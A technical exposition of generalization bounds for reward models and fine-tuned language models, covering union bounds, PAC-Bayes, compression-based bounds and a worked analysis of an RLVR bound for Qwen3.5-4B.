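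A better approach is to cover the logits, the scores a language model converts into token probabilities. Suppose rounding the weights changes every logit by at most s. The log-probability of each token then changes by at most 2s, and that of a 200-token response by at most 400s. At β = 0.1, DPO's implied reward difference between two such responses changes by at most 80s. A grid 80 times as fine makes up for this and adds only log 80, or 4.4, to the log cardinality for each weight. For χPO, the implied reward can be about 20 times more sensitive at V_max = 2, which adds another 3 per weight. Long responses and large ratios therefore increase the log cardinality only modestly, as long as the logits and ratios are bounded.

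The last condition is that the logarithm of the bracketing number, at the width the proof needs, must be small compared with n. With d weights and enough smoothness, this logarithm is of order d log n. Richer classes can fail the condition. Suppose a reward can be any function of one formality score, with slope at most 1. The log bracketing number of this class grows like 1/ε, so at width 1/n² it is of order n², which makes the simple bound useless. A finer method called chaining uses coarse brackets for most of the variation within the class and fine ones only for small corrections. It gives a squared error of order n^(−2/3) here, so the class is still learnable, but at a slower rate than the 1/n of the finite-class lemma.

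The extension can therefore fairly be called "trivial" for bounded classes whose members depend smoothly on a modest number of weights. For other classes, it can change the rate or fail.

### A class large enough to contain the truth

Most theorems for finite classes assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true reward function. This is hard to satisfy with a small class. If the true weights can be any real numbers, a list of 1,000 reward models chosen in advance almost certainly does not include the true function. A larger class can come closer to it but needs more data.

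The likelihood bound from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that does not assume realizability can quantify this. Suppose the true reward is linear in 10 features, with weights between −5 and 5, and a developer restricts each weight to a limited number of evenly spaced values. Rounding the weights to values spaced s apart changes a reward difference by at most s, so the part of the bound that does not shrink with more data is at most 4 log cosh(s/2), or about s²/2 for small s. The table shows the bounds on the squared Hellinger distance at δ = 0.05.

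| Values per weight | Members | Part that never shrinks | Whole bound, n = 10,000 | Whole bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 10²⁰ | 0.0050 | 0.035 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 0.00005 | 0.044 | 0.00049 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ | 0.0000005 | 0.057 | 0.00058 |

The best class size grows with the data, from 10²⁰ members at 10,000 comparisons to 10³⁰ at a million. Making the class too small is worse than making it too large. With a million comparisons, a class 10¹⁰ times too small multiplies the bound by 11, while one 10¹⁰ times too large raises it by about a fifth.

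A finer grid helps only if the true reward is linear in the chosen features. If it depends on something else, the developer has to add features, and the part of the bound that shrinks with more comparisons grows in proportion to the number of features. With 100 values per weight and a million comparisons, going from 10 features to 1,000 raises that part from 0.0003 to 0.028. With 1,000 features and only 10,000 comparisons, the bound is vacuous.

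Hong and colleagues analyze the same trade-off for a learner who collects data during training, although the feedback in their model consists of noisy numerical ratings rather than comparisons. Let ζ be the largest reward error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in R. With a KL penalty of weight β, the total loss over T rounds in reward minus penalty is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

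(1/β) · ( d_E · log(|R|T/δ) + T · ζ² ),

where d_E is a version of the eluder dimension. The first term grows with the logarithm of the class size, while the second grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, with a million reward functions, d_E = 10 and δ = 0.05, the second term overtakes the first after about 27,000 rounds if ζ = 0.1, and after about 3.2 million if ζ = 0.01. From then on a richer class would help more than additional data.

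The error ζ enters as a square because of the KL penalty. A policy that is optimal for a reward function with error at most ζ loses at most 2ζ per round regardless of β, so ζ²/β is an improvement only if β exceeds ζ/2.

The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, because it adds ζ to its exploration bonus, but developers rarely know ζ. Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses and using a model-selection method to choose among them, which adds some regret. Their condition is also strict, because ζ is large if every function in R is badly wrong on even one unusual response.

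### Stability instead of a count

Another approach avoids a union bound over the class by analyzing the learning procedure instead. A procedure is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes its performance on any example only slightly. Such a procedure does about as well on a training example as it would have without training on it, so its training performance is a good estimate of its performance on new examples.

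Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply this idea to policy training with a KL penalty. They assume that the true reward is linear in d bounded features and that the learner can access it for every response. The policy class contains the policies that are optimal for some linear reward. With high probability, the learned policy's gap to the best policy is at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of prompts. This guarantee covers the second stage of RLHF with a perfect reward model, so any error from learning the reward would add to the gap.

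Li and colleagues' main assumption is that the training prompts cover the features of every other prompt. Training prompts provide information only about directions in which the features of their responses vary, so the features of every other prompt must lie in those directions too, apart from a remainder that shrinks as 1/n. Li and colleagues also assume that each prompt has at most d possible responses, with linearly independent features. Language models do not come close to satisfying this second assumption, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses.

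Li and colleagues describe the result as dimension-free because d does not appear in the bound. But the bound contains a constant Γ₁ that is inversely related to the smallest positive eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. If the features have length at most C and vary in k directions, the eigenvalues add up to at most C², so the smallest positive one is at most C²/k. Γ₁ is therefore at least proportional to k, and the stability bound, which contains √(Γ₁/n), is of order at least √(k/n). This improves on counting when the features have 1,000 dimensions but vary in only 10 of them, but if they vary in all 1,000, the bound again depends on the dimension.

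The analysis also covers policies that gradient methods find. With full gradients, the optimization error matches the statistical error after n² steps, or 100 million steps for 10,000 prompts. With one random prompt per step, this takes n⁴ steps, or 10¹⁶ for the same number of prompts. The experiments agree with the 1/√n rate, but they use synthetic problems with 24 and 32 dimensions, and these dimensions are too close together to test whether dimension matters.

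### Linear approximation around the learned weights

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning* places no restriction on the complexity of the reward class. Chen and colleagues object that bounds based on complexity cannot be computed when the complexity is unknown, and that other bounds contain the unknown optimal parameters. They instead use a linear approximation around the learned parameters.

Near those parameters, the reward changes approximately as a weighted sum of its derivatives, which the developer can compute. The derivatives act as the features of a linear model. An argument of this kind requires the approximation to be accurate all the way to the true parameters, instead of requiring a limit on complexity. The approximation can be inaccurate there even when the learned reward function is perfect. For example, suppose the reward is w²·u, where u is a known score and w is the only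 weight. The values w = 1 and w = −1 give the same reward function, but the linear approximation around w = −1 predicts a reward of −3u at w = 1, where the true value is u. Neural networks have many such duplicates, because exchanging two hidden units changes the weights but not the function.

The derivatives from n comparisons also span at most n directions. If a reward model has a million weights and the developer has 100,000 comparisons, the linear approximation leaves at least 900,000 directions in the space of weights undetermined. To address this, Chen and colleagues propose one algorithm that restricts the parameters to a region defined by the dataset and another that uses the current parameters to choose which comparisons to collect next.

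## Counting a language model's bits

A model stored in b bits is one of at most 2^b models, so the log cardinality of its class is at most b log 2. For a small model, this limit can make an unlearnable class learnable. The reward sin(c·u) has infinite VC dimension when c can be any real number. If a computer stores c as a 64-bit number, the log cardinality is about 44, and 10,000 comparisons are enough to estimate every member's ranking accuracy to within about five percentage points.

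A language model has far too many weights for this to help. Take four billion weights of 16 bits each, and suppose that a developer measures the model's accuracy on 456,285 training prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

√( log(|H|/δ) / (2n) ),

where H is the class of all models with this architecture. The model has 64 billion bits, so the log cardinality is about 44 billion and the penalty is about 220. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous. Storing each weight in a single bit would only lower the penalty to 55. At 16 bits, a penalty of 0.05 would take about nine trillion prompts.

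Treating the weights as real numbers would give nearly the same result. A 16-bit weight adds 11.1 to the log cardinality, and the grid for linear rewards, with a spacing of 1/n, adds 11.5 per weight at n = 10,000 comparisons. The theorem for χPO has the same problem. It required 3.4 billion comparisons in the earlier example with a million policies, and it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ if the class contains every setting of a billion 16-bit weights.

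### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The union bounds so far gave every member of the class the same share of the failure probability, δ/|H|, but the proof does not need equal shares. Before seeing the data, an analyst can give each hypothesis h its own share P(h)δ, as long as the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1. For a single h, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability that the true accuracy is more than t below the measured one at no more than exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

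t(h) = √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The failure probabilities then add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class has a true accuracy of at least its measured accuracy minus t(h). The term log(1/P(h)) replaces log|H| and varies by hypothesis. If all hypotheses get equal shares, P(h) = 1/|H|, the bound is the same as the finite-class bound.

The weighted bound also covers infinite classes, provided that the analyst can number the members 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, the shares 1/(k(k + 1)) for k = 1, 2, 3, … add up to exactly 1. With 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, they give these penalties:

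| Position in the list | Share P(h) | Penalty in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹² | 3.9 |

With equal shares among only 1,000 models, the penalty for each would be 2.2 points. The weighted bound is tighter for models near the top of the list and looser for those further down. Real-valued weight vectors can't all have positive shares, because there are too many of them to fit in a numbered list, even an infinite one. At most k hypotheses can have a share of 1/k or more, so the hypotheses with positive shares always fit in such a list.

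*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits this bound to a 2001 paper by Langford and Seeger. The literature calls P a prior, but P does not have to express anyone's beliefs. Wilson (2025) explains in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the bound holds for any prior, and that a badly chosen prior only makes the bound loose. The shares must be independent of the data, for the same reason that an analyst must choose a finite class in advance.

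### From shares to file sizes

It is natural to set each model's share by the length of its description. Suppose a code gives every model its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If we flip a fair coin repeatedly, the flips start with a given string of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ). They can start with at most one of the strings, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, so P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)) is a valid set of shares, where ℓ(h) is the length of model h's string. The term log(1/P(h)) is then ℓ(h) log 2, or about 0.69 ℓ(h).

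An ordinary compressed file does not mark its own end, so the description must also include the file's length. For a file of C bits, this adds about 2 log C to the log term. If the file has 8,000 bits, its contents add about 5,500 and its length adds about 18. The shortest possible description of a model is the shortest program that produces it, and the length of that program is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute this length in general, but any compressed file of the model gives an upper bound.

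As with equal shares, the penalty is much smaller when a model makes no mistakes on the data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) proves that its true error is then at most

(ℓ(h) log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n.

For a description of 10,000 bits and 456,285 examples, this penalty is 1.5%, while the square-root penalty is 8.7 points. The smaller penalty rarely applies to comparisons because their labels are noisy.

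Short descriptions also help when test data is reused and each result guides the next attempt. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that do machine-learning research and repeatedly consult the same validation set. If a short message is enough to reproduce the agent's final model without the validation set, the union bound only has to cover the possible messages. The set of ten-token messages from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a log cardinality of 108. With 10,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 7.5 percentage points, however many experiments the agent ran.

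PAC-Bayes bounds extend the weighted union bound to real-valued weights. The learner chooses a distribution Q over models and draws a model from it at random. The bound replaces log(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence of Q from the prior P and adds a small term logarithmic in n. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner chooses a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The divergence is 1.9, compared with 11.1 for an exact 16-bit value. A network that still works when its weights shift slightly gets a tighter bound because the learner doesn't have to specify them precisely.

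### Compressing a whole model

In 2018, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* used compression to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for image classifiers of practical size, and called them "far from tight". The paper estimated that a sharp bound would require compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size it had achieved. The square-root penalty at that size would still be about 26 percentage points with ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

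Language models have much more training data. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained a non-vacuous bound for versions of LLaMA2-70B that store its 70 billion weights at two to four bits each. They treated each of 1.2 trillion training tokens as a data point. Because tokens in a document depend on one another, the proof uses a martingale argument, as do the bounds for comparisons collected during training. At two bits per weight, the square-root term is 0.20. This term multiplies the range of the loss, which the paper keeps finite by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. With 10% uniform guessing, the range is about 18 bits and the penalty is about 3.6 bits per token. Guessing at random among 32,000 tokens gives a loss of 15 bits per token.

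The guarantee covers the average loss on newly drawn next tokens for contexts from the training data, but it does not cover new contexts. Earlier bounds covered new documents, but only for heavily compressed models that wrote ungrammatical text.

A larger model does not always need a longer description. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes models through training data that models generate. With two billion training tokens, its bound on the loss per token fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats (units of the natural logarithm) as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights, while bounds based on rounding the trained weights got worse with size.

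### Describing only the change

In these calculations, LLaMA2-70B had about 17 training tokens for every weight, whereas fine-tuning a model with four billion weights on 456,285 prompts provides only about one prompt for every 8,800 weights. No plausible compression of the whole model would then be enough for a useful bound. But if the base model existed before the prompts were drawn, it can count as part of the decoder, and the description only has to specify what fine-tuning changed.

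*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running unit tests. RLVR uses neither human comparisons of responses nor a learned reward model. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so the average reward is the model's accuracy.

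Let h be a fine-tuned change to the base model, with a description of C(h) bits. The developer samples k answers to each of m prompts and computes their average reward. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected reward on new prompts is at least this average minus

(1 + 1/√k) · √( (C(h) log 2 + 2 log C(h) + log(2/δ)) / (2m) ),

for every h at once.

The factor 1 + 1/√k comes from adding the bounds on two errors. There is a prompt error because the m prompts may be easier than average, and a generation error because the k answers to each prompt may be luckier than average. Applying Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound with δ/2 bounds each error. The generation error involves mk independent answers instead of m prompts, so its bound is smaller by a factor of √k. With 64 answers per prompt, the bound on the generation error is an eighth of the bound on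 the prompt error.

The union bound requires all the hypotheses to share the same random data, but each model samples its own answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang solve this with the Gumbel-max trick, which chooses the next token by adding independent Gumbel noise to every token's log-probability and taking the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it. The developer can treat all the noise as drawn in advance, so that every model's answer is a fixed function of the prompt and the noise.

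For a penalty of about 0.1 with 500,000 prompts, the description can be at most 14,000 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes. The theorem places no conditions on how the developer finds h, so training can use a much larger model as long as the final result is small. The pipeline has three steps:

1. RLVR trains a teacher with LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights alone and learns small matrices to add to them.
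2. A student with a far smaller adapter writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token. The adapter, a TinyLoRA, has 16 adjustable numbers in each of 249 places, or 3,984 in all. Fixed random matrices and the base model's own weights determine how these numbers change the model.
3. Quantization rounds each number to one of five values.

The description lists which of five values each number takes. It uses another 80 bits for the values themselves and 4 bits for the choice among ten quantization settings, which has to be counted because all ten were tried and the best was kept. In programming, more than 80% of the numbers take the same value near zero, so the list compresses to less than one bit per number.

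### The results for Qwen3.5-4B

Zhu, Alur and Kang tested the pipeline on Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, in four domains. The bound was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's. With 95% confidence for each domain, fine-tuning therefore improves accuracy on new prompts from the same distribution.

The next table applies their formula to the description lengths they report, with all errors in percentage points. To save computation, they averaged the reward over a random subsample of 4,096 prompts, which adds an error of 2.2 points. This error needs no union bound because the student is fixed before the subsample is drawn.

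| Domain | Training prompts | Description in bits | Prompt error | Generation error | Total with subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 |

The totals reproduce the reported gap of 6 to 11 points, but the reported breakdown fits less well. It puts the prompt error at 7–8 points in the first three domains. With 456,285 prompts, an error of that size corresponds to a description of roughly 6,400 to 8,400 bits, which matches the description length for mathematics. The descriptions for programming and general knowledge are only about half as long and give a prompt error of around 5 points, which reaches 7–8 only if the subsampling error is included.

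The mathematics student differs from its base model by less than a kilobyte, while the base model takes up eight gigabytes. The students kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, so most of what RLVR added in these domains has a very short description given the base model. One plausible reason is that the base model already had most of the necessary skills, and training mainly made it use them more reliably.

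Removing parts of the pipeline made the bounds worse. Training the tiny adapter directly with RLVR, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15 points on average. Ordinary LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds at every level of quantization, even with rank-1 matrices, the smallest possible. A rank-1 adapter is more than 500 times the budget of a few kilobytes. The penalty grows with the square root of the description length, so if a description that fits the budget has a penalty of 0.1, the adapter has a penalty of at least 2.2.

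A smaller base model did not solve the problem. With rank-1 LoRA on Qwen3.5-2B, the bound was barely above random guessing and below the base model's own accuracy. Rounding to one bit per number lowered the students' accuracy too much, but beyond a certain precision, each extra bit raised the penalty by more than it raised accuracy.

### What the guarantee depends on

The prompts must be independent draws from the distribution of prompts the model will receive in use. This may be roughly true when developers specialize a model for a stable task, as they often do, but the bound does not apply if users start asking different questions.

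The base model must also be independent of the prompts, because it determines what each description means. This independence is hard to check. The general-knowledge prompts come partly from public benchmarks such as MMLU and MedQA, which are years older than Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5's training data included some of these questions, the model may answer them more accurately than new ones, and the theorem does not account for that.

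Fresh test data give a tighter guarantee with less effort. In a second theorem, Zhu, Alur and Kang bound accuracy on a new set of labeled prompts not used in training. This bound doesn't depend on the model's description length, because the model is fixed before the data are collected. With 4,096 prompts and 64 answers to each, the penalty is 2.4 points for any model, including the teacher. They used this theorem to test students outside their own domains. All twelve combinations gave non-vacuous bounds, and nine of the bounds exceeded the base model's accuracy. A developer who can collect new labeled prompts therefore doesn't need compression to certify a model. Compression bounds are useful when all the labeled data went into training, or when the aim is to understand why training works.

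### Whether compression explains generalization

Wilson argues that these bounds explain why large networks generalize. The usual puzzle is that a network can fit random labels perfectly and yet do well on new data when the labels are real. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity describe what the whole class could fit, so they give the same value in both cases, whereas description length measures the particular model that training found and can differ between them.

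A model that fits n random comparison labels almost certainly needs a description of about n bits. There are fewer than 2^b descriptions shorter than b bits, and each fixes one set of predictions, so the probability that any of them matches n coin flips is less than 2^(b−n). With a description of n bits, the penalty is √(log 2 / 2), or 0.59, for every n, so the bound on the error is 59%, which is worse than guessing. A model that fits real labels with a description much shorter than n bits gets a useful bound, even if its architecture could have memorized all the labels.

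This explains why a compressible model generalizes, but not why training produces one. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks tend more strongly toward simple functions and calls the reason an open question. The pipeline for RLVR trains a separate student model to be simple, which lowers accuracy by 6 to 11 points in three of the four domains. The bound applies to the student, so it doesn't rule out that the teacher may have memorized some of its training data.

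*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) extends an error bound from a compressed model to the original by measuring how often the two disagree on unlabeled data. The original model's error is at most the compressed model's error plus the rate of disagreement, because whenever the original is wrong, either the compressed model is also wrong or the two disagree. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the bound was 20% for the compressed model and 35% for the original, whose test error was 5.8%. The bound counts every disagreement as an error by the original, although most were probably mistakes by the compressed model.

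Bazinet and colleagues first trained the network on half of the training set and then compressed only the later changes, which took up about 0.03 kilobytes and barely improved the model, if at all. The bound for the compressed model is therefore tight mostly because the model was tested on data that the first stage had not used. For RLVR, the compressed changes account for the whole improvement over the base model, so they are better evidence that something learned from the data has a short description.

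Researchers also disagree about which kind of compression matters. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, treat the question as unresolved and propose a measure that does not require compressing the weights. They divide the training data into blocks and predict each block's labels with a model trained on the earlier blocks. Their measure, the prequential regret, is the total log loss of these predictions minus the final model's loss on the same labels. For networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, they prove that the expected regret is at least as large as a certain description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. But the regret measures how badly partly trained models predict new labels, so the strong correlation is not surprising.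 The theorem also does not suit comparisons well, because a model that fit them almost perfectly would be memorizing noise.

### RLHF with a shifting reward model

In RLHF, a bound must also account for errors in the learned reward model. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the objective a developer measures and the true reward minus the KL penalty. Their bound is the sum of three errors.

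The first is the sampling error, which comes from having only n prompts and K responses to each. Developers usually estimate the KL penalty from log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) for sampled responses, and they clip extreme values to between −τ and τ so that a few rare responses do not dominate. With rewards between 0 and 1, each term then has a range of 1 + 2βτ, and the sampling error for a policy fixed in advance is at most

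(1 + 2βτ) · ( √( log(4/δ)/(2n) ) + √( log(4/δ)/(2nK) ) ).

With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is 0.067. For a policy chosen using the data, a PAC-Bayes version adds the KL divergence of Q from the prior P to the logarithm and replaces 4/δ with 8/δ. If the developer picks one of M checkpoints that were trained without these prompts, and P weights them equally, the added term is log M. With 20 checkpoints, the sampling error rises to 0.090.

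The second is the reward shift error, which is at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution multiplied by a coefficient that measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. If the prompts have the same distribution in both cases, this coefficient is √C(π), the same factor as in the proof for χPO. For a reward model with an error of 0.05, the product is 0.07 when the policy's coverage coefficient is 2. When it is 17,000, like that of the 200-token policy, the product is 6.5, and the whole bound is vacuous regardless of the number of prompts.

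The third is the bias from clipping, which does not shrink with more data either. Lowering the threshold τ reduces the sampling error but increases this bias. Tang and colleagues show that the best τ clips a fraction of responses equal to twice the bracketed sum in the sampling error, or about 4.4% in the example.

The theorem takes the reward model's error as given and does not bound it in terms of the number of comparisons. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot observe this error from pairwise labels. Part of it may be impossible to learn, because it includes a constant for each prompt, which comparisons do not determine.

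The paper gives no numerical bounds for actual language models in its main text. It gives a formula for the KL divergence when training ends near a stable optimum and the weights fluctuate around it, but the divergence adds up over all the weights. If each of a billion weights contributed only 0.001, the total would be a million. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error would then be at least 7, even without the factor for clipping.

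### Reward models trained on comparisons

No one seems to have published a compression bound for a reward model trained on human comparisons. The closest results are PAC-Bayes bounds. *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning* (2025) proves one for reward models under any loss between 0 and 1, and *VRM* (2026) proves one for the share of pairs a reward model ranks incorrectly. Using either to guarantee a large network's performance requires finding a distribution over models that performs well and has a small divergence from a prior chosen in advance.

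The method of Zhu, Alur and Kang would be simpler to apply here than in RLVR, because a reward model ranks two given responses without generating any text, so there is no generation error. Suppose a reward model were fine-tuned with an adapter as small as the ones above on 92,900 comparisons, the number in the summarization experiments of Huang et al. and Swamy et al. At δ = 0.05, the penalty would be about 17 percentage points for a description of 7,726 bits and 11 points for one of 3,426 bits. If the model ranked 75% of the training pairs correctly, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it would rank at least 58% of new pairs correctly with the longer description, or 64% with the shorter one. Both figures are better than chance, but it is an open empirical question whether so small an adapter can learn human preferences that well. The guarantee would also cover only pairs like those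 in the data.
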